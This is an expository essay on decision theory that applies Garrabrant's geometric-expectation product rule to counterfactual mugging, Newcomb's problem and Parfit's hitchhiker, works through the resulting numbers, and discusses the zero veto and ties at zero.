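# Counterfactual mugging and zero-value worlds under geometric updateless decision theory

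## 2009: counterfactual mugging and the updateless agent who pays

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. A predictor asks an agent for money after a coin toss has gone against the agent. Paying brings no benefit, but had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have given a much larger sum to an agent that would pay when asked. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, asked whether the agent should pay. He posted the problem on LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started that February and that became the main place for discussing it.

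The usual argument for paying adds up the agent's payoffs from heads and tails, weighted by probability. Since 2022, some writers have started from this argument but multiplied the payoffs instead, which can reverse the conclusion when one outcome leaves the agent with nothing.

### The case and its two worlds

In Nesov's story, Omega, a reliable predictor that never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega can make this prediction even if it never asks you for the money. Nothing else depends on your answer, and you will not meet Omega again. Nesov also specifies that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of quantum branches, which rules out paying in the hope that a copy of you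 in another branch collects the prize.

A *world* is one complete way things might turn out, fixed independently of what the agent chooses. Here there are two, the mugged world, where the coin lands tails, and the rewarded world, where it lands heads. The agent's choice affects only how much money it has in each. A *policy* is a full plan for what the agent does after each thing it might observe. Omega asks for money only on tails, so the only two policies that matter are to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent gives to the worlds before it observes anything, here one half each.

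| Policy | Mugged world (½) | Rewarded world (½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column is the sum of each world's amount times its probability. For the policy of paying, that is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000 − 50 = +4,950.

### Why an agent that updates keeps its money

An *updateful* agent updates its probabilities on what it has observed and then picks the best act. Omega asks for the $100 only if the coin lands tails, so the request raises the agent's probability of tails from one half to one. The agent now gives the $10,000 a probability of zero. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses.

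Both standard decision theories lead to this answer, as LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the problem explains. A causal decision theorist judges an act by what it causes, and paying cannot change how the coin landed. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. If the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, learning that it paid gives it no evidence that it will receive the $10,000.

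Now suppose the same agent hears about the game before the toss. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and the agent declines. After signing, even an updateful agent pays on tails, because paying loses $100 and refusing loses $1,000. Omega can foresee this, so it hands over the $10,000 on heads. Before the toss, signing is therefore worth $4,950 and not signing is worth nothing, as both causal and evidential theorists can calculate. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the two theories as dynamically inconsistent because their followers refuse when Omega asks, yet would have seen the value of agreeing if consulted earlier. There is little dispute about the value of committing beforehand. People disagree about the agent who never had the chance to commit, like the one in Nesov's story, who learns of the game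 only after the coin has landed.

One argument for paying anyway is that the contract is unnecessary. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) make this argument about a related puzzle, but it also applies here. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to act predictably as though one had. A binding arrangement takes foresight and may cost money, and its only benefit is to ensure the act.

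A LessWrong commenter raised a good objection to this in 2009, arguing that the right answer depends on when the optimizing is done. Before the toss, the best program is one that pays. After the toss, the best program keeps the $100 and, if more Omegas seem likely, becomes trustworthy from then on. The commenter saw these as two mathematical problems with two solutions, and asked why one program should have to solve both. Nesov replied that any plan an agent could adopt after seeing tails is one it could have written down earlier as its plan for tails. That is true, and it shows that the agent gains no new options after the toss, but not that it should keep scoring its options by the earlier probabilities, which is what the commenter was questioning. An *updateless* agent does keep using those probabilities. It chooses a policy by its prior and follows it whatever it later observes.

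### What Wei Dai's theory changed

Wei Dai (2009) gave the first general design for such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai posted it on August 13, almost five months after Nesov's puzzle, and the name "updateless decision theory", or UDT, came later. Dai writes from the standpoint of a program, S, that receives an input X (all its memories and sensory data) and must return an output. S has a list of programs, each of which might be its universe. For each possible output, S computes how all of those programs would run if it returned that output on input X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. S never uses X to remove worlds from the list and rescale the probabilities of the rest. It may ignore a world that its output cannot affect, but only because that world adds the same amount to the expected utility of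 every option. In the mugging, the output does affect the rewarded world, so S includes that world in the calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, separate two ideas in this design. The first is policy selection: the agent compares whole maps from observations to actions, finds the best map, and only then looks up the action it prescribes for its actual observation. Such an agent can always imitate one that updates, because "do whatever looks best given what you have seen" is itself a policy, so choosing among policies can never do worse as judged by the prior. An agent that updates cannot always imitate one that selects policies.

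An updateless agent still responds to evidence, though the name may suggest otherwise. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. A program must state the probability of red before each draw, and its score depends on the accuracy of its forecasts. Its best policy is to answer one half at first, four ninths after a red ball, and so on, exactly as a Bayesian who updates would. The two kinds of agent choose differently when what the agent would do after one observation affects what it gets in a world where it never makes that observation.

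The other idea is that Omega's forecast on heads and the agent's act on tails come from the same computation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe giving the same answer to the same sum. By choosing to pay, the agent determines the computation's output wherever it runs, including in Omega's forecast. Without this link, the agent would have to treat the forecast as a fixed fact, and its policy would not affect whether it gets the $10,000.

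McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule out in symbols, following a revision that Dai made in 2010. For every map *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, M(*f*, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements *f*, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent does this once, before any input arrives. It then follows the map with the highest total, and on input X it simply returns that map's output. The 2009 version chose an output for the input at hand, where the revision chooses the whole map together. In the mugging only one input calls for a decision, so both versions pay.

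Dai requires only that paying make a favorable prediction sufficiently more likely, but does not calculate how much more likely. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *q* whichever policy the agent has, the expected value of paying is 5,000*q* − 50 and that of refusing is 5,000(1 − *q*). Paying is therefore better when *q* exceeds 0.505, which is barely above chance.

The prior matters much more. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Someone who will meet No-mega with probability *p*, and Omega otherwise, does better by refusing when 10,000*p* exceeds 4,950(1 − *p*), which with Nesov's amounts means when *p* is above about 33%. Other readers replied that an agent has no more reason to expect No-mega than a being who rewards the opposite choice, so the two roughly cancel, whereas the Omega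 of the story has actually appeared. This seems a fair defense of paying in Nesov's case. Still, the expected gain of $4,950 depends on one particular prior, and an updateless agent with a strange prior will keep following whatever policy that prior favors, however odd.

### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Two older puzzles also involve a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take both of two boxes or only the second. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. An agent who takes only B gets $1,000,000 when the predictor is right and $0 when she is wrong, for an expected value of $990,000. An agent who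 takes both gets $1,000 when she is right and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, for an expected value of $11,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, reasoning that the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists take only B, as does an agent who follows UDT.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is dying in a desert when a driver offers a lift into the city in return for $1,000, payable from a cash machine on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and leaves behind anyone she thinks will not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares count death as a loss of $1,000,000. (The version that circulated on the forum in 2009, which LessWrong's *Parfit’s Hitchhiker* quotes, sets the fare at $100.) If the driver is equally accurate about honest promises and lies, an agent with a policy of paying loses $1,000 when she judges it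 correctly and $1,000,000 when she does not, an average loss of $10,990. An agent with a policy of refusing loses $1,000,000 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, an average loss of $990,000. A follower of UDT pays. Causal and evidential theorists would refuse once safe in the city, because paying would then only lose them money, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert.

In both puzzles, the agent who gives something up is usually the one who gains from being disposed to do so. The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because of its policy. In counterfactual mugging, the agent whom Omega asks for $100 gains nothing by paying, because the benefit goes to a version of itself that would have existed had the coin landed heads. A LessWrong entry uses the terms "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" for this difference and classes counterfactual mugging as mixed-upside. The same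 entry describes a variant in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An updateless agent comes out $9,900 ahead whichever way the coin lands, while an updateful one gets nothing. The variant is a good argument for caring what one would have done had the coin landed the other way, but it cannot settle the original case, in which an agent who pays after tails ends up poorer.

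### A loss in one world against a gain in another

Two months before he posted his decision theory, Dai wrote about the justification for adding up value across worlds in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009). An agent satisfies the axiom of independence if, for any outcomes A, B and C and any probability *p*, it prefers A to B exactly when it prefers the gamble "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" to the gamble "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". Applied to worlds, this means that what the agent wants in one world does not depend on what happens in the others. The agent can then score each world separately and average the scores. Dai gives the natural reason for accepting the axiom, which is that only one of the worlds is actual, so the others should make no difference.

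That reason is hard to reconcile with paying Omega. An updateful agent would keep its $100 for the same reason, that only one world is actual, whereas an agent who pays has already let a world that is not actual influence its decision. The axiom may still be sound, but an updateless agent needs a different defense of it.

Nesov replied to Dai that independence is an approximation that fails because agents in different possible worlds can trade with each other. His example has two equally likely worlds with one agent in each. Each agent can either advance its own goals modestly or advance the other's goals more. If each serves the other's goals, both sets of goals do better in expectation, judged before anyone knows which world is real. Nesov suggested that counterfactual mugging raises the same conceptual problem. The comparison is imperfect because the trade can benefit both agents' goals,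 while in the mugging the entire gain falls in the rewarded world and the entire loss in the mugged one.

In its general form, Dai's design allows a utility function over the whole list of histories, one history for each world. The weighted average is the special case where the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. For the mugging, Dai uses this special case, assumes utility equals money, and starts the agent with $100. An agent who pays ends with $0 in the mugged world and $10,100 in the rewarded one, an average of $5,050. An agent who refuses has $100 in both, so the advantage of paying is $4,950, as before.

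If the agent starts with $1,000,000 instead, paying leaves it with $999,900 or $1,010,000, an average of $1,004,950. The advantage is again $4,950 because this calculation treats utility as money, so $100 gained on heads cancels $100 lost on tails, whether the agent who loses it has a fortune left or nothing. A curved utility function can account for the last $100 being worth more to its owner than $100 out of a million. If utility is the square root of the balance, Dai's agent with its $100 compares about 50 for paying with 10 for refusing. It still pays, because wealth in one world makes up for having nothing in the other.

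## 2022: multiplying across worlds, and why a zero blocks a policy

If an agent multiplies the values of its worlds instead of adding them, wealth in one world can no longer make up for having nothing in another. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2022), in *The Geometric Expectation*, gave the general formula for this way of combining values. Applied to worlds and policies, it yields the *product rule*, which ranks each policy π by

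G(π) = Π u(w, π)^p(w),

where the product runs over the possible worlds w, p(w) is the prior probability of w, and u(w, π) is the value of w if the agent follows π. Garrabrant calls G the geometric expectation. When there are *n* equally likely worlds, it is the *n*th root of the product of their values, which is the ordinary geometric mean. The exponents give improbable worlds less influence, because a positive number raised to a power near zero is close to one, and multiplying by one changes nothing.

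Suppose two worlds, heads and tails, are equally likely. A steady policy is worth 10 in each, and a lopsided policy is worth 2 on heads and 40 on tails.

| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Ordinary average | Geometric expectation | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | √100 = 10 | 2.30 |
| Lopsided | 2 | 40 | 21 | √80 ≈ 8.94 | 2.19 |

The lopsided policy scores more than twice as high as the steady one under averaging, but lower under the product rule. Switching from steady to lopsided divides the value on heads by five and multiplies the value on tails by only four, so the product falls. If tails had a probability above about 54%, the extra weight on that world would reverse the product rule's ranking.

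The last column gives the same ranking as the one before it. Taking the logarithm of G turns the product into a sum, ln G(π) = Σ p(w) × ln u(w, π). Since a number's logarithm rises with the number, the policy with the highest G also has the highest expected logarithm. Garrabrant prefers the product because its units make sense. The geometric expectation of a sum of money is in dollars, but it is hard to say what a "log dollar" is.

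This equivalence makes the product rule less radical than it looks. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the standard conditions under which an agent acts as though it maximizes expected utility. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proves that an agent satisfies these axioms exactly when some positive-valued function represents its preferences through the geometric expectation. So as long as every value is positive, an agent that follows the product rule maximizes expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of value. But if the values have a meaning independent of how they are combined, as dollars and lives do, two people can agree on what every outcome is worth and still choose differently because one adds and the other multiplies.

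### Nash's bargainers and Kelly's gambler

The product first appeared in a theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but must agree on how. He set each person's utility at zero if they make no deal. He required that no available bargain be better for both than the chosen one, that removing rejected options leave the choice unchanged, and that people in symmetrical positions gain equally. He proved that only the bargain that maximizes the product of the two gains meets these conditions.

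In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. The solution has Bill give a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's utilities, Bill gives up 8 and receives 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, which add up to 17 and multiply to 60. If Bill gave only the book for the same three items, he would gain 18 and Jack would gain nothing. That trade has a higher total, but its product is zero. Jack's zero means that he values what he has after the trade as much as what he started with. A bargainer's zero therefore depends on what he would have without a deal, and it can differ from the zero of someone who has lost everything.

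Six years later, the same mathematics appeared in a paper on gambling. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that carries results before the betting closes, but with errors. If the wire is right 60% of the time and bets pay even money, staking everything on each bet maximizes the gambler's average capital, which grows by 20% per bet. After ten bets, the average is about 6.2 times the starting amount, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of being broke. Kelly's gambler instead stakes the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of capital, here 20%. This gambler's money grows by about 2% per bet in the long run, and with probability one it eventually overtakes the money of a gambler who always stakes any other fixed fraction.

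Kelly justified the logarithm by the fact that the gambler reinvests his winnings, so his capital grows by multiplication from bet to bet. He did not assume that a dollar matters less to a rich gambler than to a poor one. If the gambler's wife allowed him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximize his ordinary expected winnings.

Garrabrant treats Nash's solution and Kelly's betting as one pattern, in which someone maximizes a geometric expectation under uncertainty. Nash's solution does this with utility for someone who does not know which bargainer they are, and Kelly's betting does it with wealth for someone who does not know how the coin will land. The post is part of the 2022 sequence *Geometric Rationality*. Garrabrant uses that title as a name for techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of "natural features" of the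 world or the self.

Kelly's argument relies on money carrying over to later rounds, so a one-off choice needs a different argument. Garrabrant's is about fairness between the people one might turn out to be. Suppose someone with $100 can bet at even odds on either side of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Garrabrant proposes that the future self who sees heads owns $60 and the one who sees tails owns $40. Each bets its share on its own world. The $40 on tails cancels $40 of the bet on heads, leaving $20 on heads, which is the bet Kelly's formula recommends. This argument depends on treating possible selves as owners with claims on each other. Anyone who thinks a self who never comes to exist has no claim can accept Kelly's theorem and still reject Garrabrant's argument for a single toss.

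### The veto and the tie

Suppose the first table had a third policy, worth nothing on heads and 1,000,000 on tails. Its ordinary average would be 500,000, by far the highest of the three. But its geometric expectation would be √(0 × 1,000,000) = 0, so it would rank below the other two, and even below a policy worth one hundredth of a point in each world. This effect is called the *zero veto* because, under the product rule, a policy that leaves any possible world at zero ranks at the bottom. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, an essay posted no later than May 2024, describes the effect in terms of money, where an agent that multiplies will not accept any risk of complete bankruptcy, whatever the prize.

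A zero-value world blocks a policy however unlikely that world is, because zero raised to any positive power is zero, which makes the whole product zero. This is odd, since the product rule otherwise gives improbable worlds very little influence. If a world has a probability of one in a thousand, cutting its value from 10 to 0.01 lowers the geometric expectation by only about 0.7%. To halve the expectation, the world's value would have to be divided by 2^1000, roughly a one followed by 301 zeros.

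Zero has no logarithm, so for the logarithmic version StrivingForLegibility sets the logarithm of zero to minus infinity, which no finite gain elsewhere can offset. The 2024 essay favors the product because zero raised to a positive power is defined. Both treatments rank a policy with a zero last. Allowing zeros ends the equivalence with expected utility, because an ordinary utility function takes only finite values, and the product rule now violates the continuity axiom.

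A different problem arises when every available policy leaves some world at zero. All of them then score zero, so the product rule cannot rank them. A single hopeless world can cause this *tie at zero*. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid destroys everything of value, whatever the agent does. The steady and lopsided policies then both score zero, as does a policy that wastes every opportunity in the worlds without the asteroid. The 2024 essay points out that a careful Bayesian gives no possibility a probability of exactly zero, so some worthless world will always be among the possibilities and every real choice will end in a tie.

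A natural repair for the asteroid case is to leave that world out. If it had the same positive value under every policy, it would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But leaving it out is an addition to the rule, and it doesn't break ties in which different policies give zero value in different worlds. Imagine a doctor who must choose between two treatments without knowing which of two fatal diseases a patient has. Each treatment cures one disease and is useless against the other. If one disease has a probability of 99% and death counts as zero, averaging strongly favors the treatment for the likely disease. The product rule scores both treatments at zero and gives the doctor no reason to prefer either.

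### What counts as zero

Unlike averaging, the product rule does not work as well with negative values as with positive ones. Values of −4 and 9 in two equally likely worlds give the square root of −36, which is not a real number. Values of −4 and −9 give √36 = 6, so a policy that is bad in both worlds would beat one worth 5 in each. Eric Neyman raised this limitation in a comment on Garrabrant's post, noting that most things one might want to maximize, including utility, can be negative.

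As a fix, another reader suggested adding a constant to every value so that none is negative, which is possible if utility has a lower bound. Neyman asked how large the constant should be, since its size affects what the agent chooses. In the first table, adding 10 to every value makes the steady policy worth 20 in both worlds and the lopsided one worth 12 and 50. The geometric expectations become 20 and √600 ≈ 24.5, so the lopsided policy now wins. Any constant above about 0.91 reverses the ranking. With a constant of a million, the scores are almost exactly a million plus the ordinary averages, so a large enough constant effectively turns the product rule back into averaging.

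Changing the units doesn't cause this problem. Doubling every value doubles every score, and doubling the values in only one world still multiplies all the scores by the same factor. This is why Nash did not need to compare Bill's units of utility with Jack's. Compared with averaging, the product rule needs less information about the scale of values in each world but more about where zero lies.

Another commenter on Garrabrant's post gave the example of a fair coin that pays $0.01 on one side and $100 on the other. The geometric expectation of the payment is √(0.01 × 100) = $1, although its ordinary average is just over $50. Someone who valued bets this way would soon sell everything they owned for very little. If the same person has $1,000 and counts total wealth, the two outcomes are $1,000.01 and $1,100, with a geometric expectation of about $1,048.81, so the coin is worth $48.81. Replacing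 the one cent with zero would reduce the coin's value from $1 to zero if the payment is considered alone, but by only about half a cent if total wealth is counted.

The commenter wanted to know what rule makes the first calculation wrong. One reply was that an agent should maximize its whole bank account, not the addition to it. That resolves the coin case, and it suits Kelly's gambler, who can't bet again once the balance reaches zero. The rule is harder to apply to the total value of a world. A person with an empty account may still have a salary, friends and good health, so a world in which that person is broke still has value. How convincing a zero veto is therefore depends on the reason for placing zero where it is. Garrabrant's phrase "natural features" refers to quantities like wealth, which have an obvious zero. In the last post of the sequence, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*,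 Garrabrant identifies the unexplained origin of the zero points as a flaw that the earlier posts had not drawn attention to, and offers no general answer.

### Averaging over outcomes, multiplying over goals

Garrabrant's full proposal goes beyond the simple product rule. It starts from several utility functions, which may belong to different people or to different parts of one person, and gives each a weight. A lottery L then receives the score

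V(L) = Π [Σ L(o) × U(o)]^P(U).

The sum inside the brackets is the ordinary expected value of the utility function U over the outcomes o, which have probabilities L(o). The product multiplies these expected values across the utility functions, with each value raised to the power of its function's weight P(U). A lottery scores zero only if someone's expected utility is zero, so a single outcome worth zero to someone does not by itself block the lottery.

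For example, suppose two people with equal weights want different prizes, and each values the preferred prize at 1 and the other at 0. Giving either prize for certain scores √(1 × 0) = 0. Tossing a fair coin gives each person an expected utility of ½, for a score of √(½ × ½) = ½. The nested rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results, which no expected-utility agent does. If the inner average were also a product, every option would score zero. More generally, StrivingForLegibility shows that a product of products is equivalent to one large product, which removes the preference for randomizing.

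Some bargaining theorists see that preference as a fault. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) proposes an axiom of "no benefit of randomization", under which an option that the parties would choose without lotteries must remain acceptable when lotteries are allowed. Nash's solution does not always satisfy this axiom. In the two-prize example, it selects the coin toss once a coin is available.

The preference for randomizing also conflicts with the axiom of independence, under which adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options cannot change which is better. Later in the sequence, Garrabrant argues against the axiom with the example of a married couple choosing a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these two options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Moving there would be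 much better for him than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice. They decide to take the job if Bob gets the offer and move to Atlanta if he doesn't.

The following utilities fit the story, though Garrabrant gives no numbers for it. Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 10. Alice values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 1 each. Bob and Alice each have a weight of one half.

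| Plan | Bob's expected utility | Alice's expected utility | Nested score | Ordinary average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 2.0 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 3.39 | 4.8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1.0 | 2.97 | 4.9 |

When there is no job in prospect, choosing Boston over Atlanta quadruples Bob's expected utility and cuts Alice's to a third, which raises the product. Once Bob has an 80% chance of California, the same choice raises his expected utility by only 7% and lowers hers by 29%, which lowers the product. The ordinary average favors Boston both times, as the independence axiom requires.

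The usual argument against such a couple is that someone could exploit them by waiting until the offer falls through, then charging them a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, which they supposedly prefer. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They chose a policy for every possible outcome, including the worlds where the offer comes through and Bob does very well. Because the couple is updateless, they still count those worlds after learning that the offer has failed.

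A commenter objected that the axiom could survive if the outcomes were described more fully. The couple could then treat "Atlanta after a failed job offer" and "Atlanta with no offer in prospect" as separate outcomes and value them differently. This is possible, but each outcome would have to include how likely the offer had been, because with the utilities above, the couple switches from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of an offer exceeds one in eighteen. Independence would rule out very little if outcomes were described in that much detail.

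In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant connects this case to counterfactual mugging. The argument that every rational agent must have a utility function assumes that the agent's preferences follow its updated probabilities, and counterfactual mugging suggests that an agent with stable preferences will not let them. This weakens one defense of independence but does not favor multiplying across worlds, because an expected-value agent that pays Omega is also updateless, and its ranking of policies satisfies independence.

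### One person divided among worlds

Another of Garrabrant's examples applies the nested rule to a single person, two-thirds of whom wants to save the world and one-third of whom wants to play video games. There are five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour spent saving the world is *i* times as effective in world *i* as in world 1. The person chooses the share of time, *pᵢ*, to spend saving the world in each world *i*.

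Suppose first that there are two parties to the bargain, one for each goal, and that each cares about its total across all five worlds. The person then maximizes

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3).

The best policy is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and never in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the wish to play. A person may care whether other worlds are saved, but someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are in, so play in world 1 doesn't satisfy the player in world 5.

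Garrabrant therefore divides the player into five, one per world, each with a weight of one-fifteenth and a utility of 1 − *pᵢ*. The part that wants to save the world stays undivided and keeps its weight of two-thirds. The best policy is now *pᵢ* = (*i* − 1)/*i*, so the person spends none of their time saving the world in world 1, and a half, two-thirds, three-quarters and four-fifths of it in worlds 2 to 5 respectively.

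To prove this, we count the world-saver's utility ten times and each player's once, to match their weights, and multiply the utility of the player in world *i* by 10*i*, which does not affect the ranking. The resulting fifteen numbers always add up to 150, so their ordinary average is 10, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average. The policy above makes all fifteen numbers equal to 10, so their geometric mean is also 10, the maximum.

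Garrabrant calls this roughly the "most updateless" version of the example, since it allows as much trade between worlds as possible. In world 1, the part that wants to save the world gives up all its time in exchange for most of the time in world 5, where an hour does five times as much good. Nesov had suggested in his reply to Dai that agents in different possible worlds could trade this way.

Whether a zero blocks a policy also depends on how the player is divided into parties. A policy with no play in worlds 3, 4 and 5 still gives a single player representing all five worlds two worlds' worth of games, but if each world has its own player, three of them get nothing and the policy's score is zero. The simple product rule uses the finest such division, with a separate factor for every world.

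## The 2009 cases under the 2022 rule: one mugging, Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker

Nesov stated his payoffs as gains and losses, and a loss of $100 would give the product rule a negative number to multiply. To apply the rule to counterfactual mugging, we need to know how much the agent ends up with in each world. Suppose it has W dollars before Omega appears, the same in both worlds, and counts nothing else as valuable. An agent who pays ends with W − 100 in the mugged world and W + 10,000 in the rewarded one, while an agent who refuses keeps W in both. The two worlds are equally likely, so paying has the higher geometric expectation if

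(W + 10,000)(W − 100) > W².

The left side multiplies out to W² + 9,900W − 1,000,000. Paying is therefore better when 9,900W exceeds 1,000,000, which means when W exceeds about $101.01. Neither Nesov nor Garrabrant published this calculation. It applies Garrabrant's formula to Nesov's amounts, and the figures below for Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker are applications of the same kind. (Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless decision theory, did publish a product across the two worlds in 2024, for a series of muggings, in *In defense of open minded UDT*.)

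| Wealth before the request | Mugged world after paying | Rewarded world after paying | Score for paying | Score for refusing | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $0 | $100 | no prize is enough |
| $101 | $1 | $10,101 | $100.50 | $101 | $10,100 |
| $102 | $2 | $10,102 | $142.14 | $102 | $5,100 |
| $200 | $100 | $10,200 | $1,009.95 | $200 | $200 |

An agent with exactly $100 refuses however large the prize, because paying leaves the mugged world at zero. *Towards a New Decision Theory* also starts its agent with $100, but Dai's agent pays because it averages the values of the two worlds. With $101, an agent that multiplies them still refuses, but by only 50 cents. With $102 it pays, and with $200 it values a policy of paying five times as much as one of refusing.

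For any prize G and any smaller loss L, at even odds, the agent pays when

W > GL/(G − L).

This threshold exceeds the loss by L²/(G − L), so the larger the prize, the less money the agent needs beyond the possible loss. With Nesov's prize, just over $1.01 beyond the $100 is enough. If the prize were only $110, the agent would need more than $1,100 in total, whereas an expected-value agent would pay for any prize above $100, regardless of wealth. Someone with $100.01 pays if the prize exceeds $1,000,100, but someone with exactly $100 doesn't pay for any prize. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* gives a condition for accepting a gamble with any probability of winning, which reduces to this one when the probability is one half. The essay also points out that the required prize grows without limit as the possible loss approaches everything the gambler has.

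When the agent's wealth is far above the threshold, multiplying and averaging give nearly the same value. For an agent with $1,000,000, the policy of paying is worth an extra $4,937 under the product rule and $4,950 under averaging. Omega's accuracy also makes little difference. If Omega misjudges the agent 1% of the time when the coin lands heads, the threshold rises from $101.01 to about $101.11. A paying agent whom Omega misjudges misses the prize but still has W, so the error doesn't add an outcome worth zero.

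Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* soon proposed versions with higher stakes. In one reader's version, Omega might have explained the secrets of friendly artificial intelligence on heads, and on tails it asks the agent to murder 15 people. In another's, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the observable universe with an ideal future, and now asks the agent to blow up the region it lives in. If we count value in such regions, paying leaves 0 in the mugged world and 11 in the rewarded one. The average is 5.5, against 1 for refusing, so an expected-value agent blows up its region. An agent using the product rule refuses, and would still refuse if Omega had offered ten billion regions.

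The rule gives the 15 people almost no protection, though. If value is the number of people alive, and both worlds have 8 billion, the agent will kill 15 in the mugged world to add 16 in the rewarded one. Someone who thinks this murder is wrong needs a different principle to explain why.

Multiplying may also seem odd in a case that occurs only once. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant says there is good reason to bet as Kelly recommends even in a single round. Garrabrant adds that people should be careful about abandoning a strategy in the last round if they have practiced it all their lives, since they are probably better at it than at the alternative. That is sensible advice for people, but an idealized agent has no such habits, so multiplying in a single mugging depends on Garrabrant's argument about fairness between the selves one might turn out to be.

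### Newcomb's problem with empty pockets

In Newcomb's problem, the danger of ending up with nothing comes from the predictor's mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares model her accuracy as a random event separate from the agent's act. She is accurate with probability 0.99 and inaccurate with probability 0.01, whatever the agent does, so these two possibilities can serve as the worlds. Suppose the agent has no other money. If it takes only box B, it gets $1,000,000 when she is right and nothing when she is wrong, for a score of

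1,000,000^0.99 × 0^0.01 = 0.

If it takes both boxes, it gets $1,000 when she is right and $1,001,000 when she is wrong, for a score of

1,000^0.99 × 1,001,000^0.01 ≈ $1,072.

The agent therefore takes both boxes and gives up a 99% chance of a million dollars to be sure of at least a thousand. If it has a little money of its own, it takes only the opaque box instead.

| Other wealth | Score for taking only B | Score for taking both | Choice |
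|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,072 | both |
| $0.01 | $832,000 | $1,072 | only B |
| $1 | $871,000 | $1,073 | only B |
| $1,000 | $934,000 | $2,128 | only B |

The two scores are equal when the agent's other wealth is about 10^−291 dollars. Any agent with more than that takes only box B. The range in which the agent takes both boxes is so narrow because the predictor is rarely wrong. The world where it errs has an exponent of 0.01, so dividing that world's value by 10^100 divides the score by only ten. In the mugging, the bad world has an exponent of one half, so it takes $1.01 to move the agent from refusing to paying. The less probable the bad world, the closer to zero its value must be before the agent avoids it, but a value of exactly zero always rules the choice out, however improbable that world is.

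As the predictor improves, the score jumps in the same way. If she cannot be wrong, the world in which she errs is impossible and drops out of the product, so taking only B scores $1,000,000 and taking both scores $1,000. But if she errs once in a trillion predictions, taking only B scores zero, and an agent with empty pockets takes both boxes. It is hard to see why anyone should care so much about the difference between one error in a trillion and none, while treating one in a trillion and one in a hundred alike. The jump comes from giving a world a value of exactly zero. An agent with a dollar gives no world that value, so its score for taking only B rises smoothly toward $1,000,001 as she becomes more accurate.

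Causal decision theorists also take both boxes, but they would do so however much money they had. The agent with no money accepts that its policy affects what the predictor puts in box B. It takes both boxes to avoid the 1% chance of leaving with nothing, and would take only box B if someone lent it a cent.

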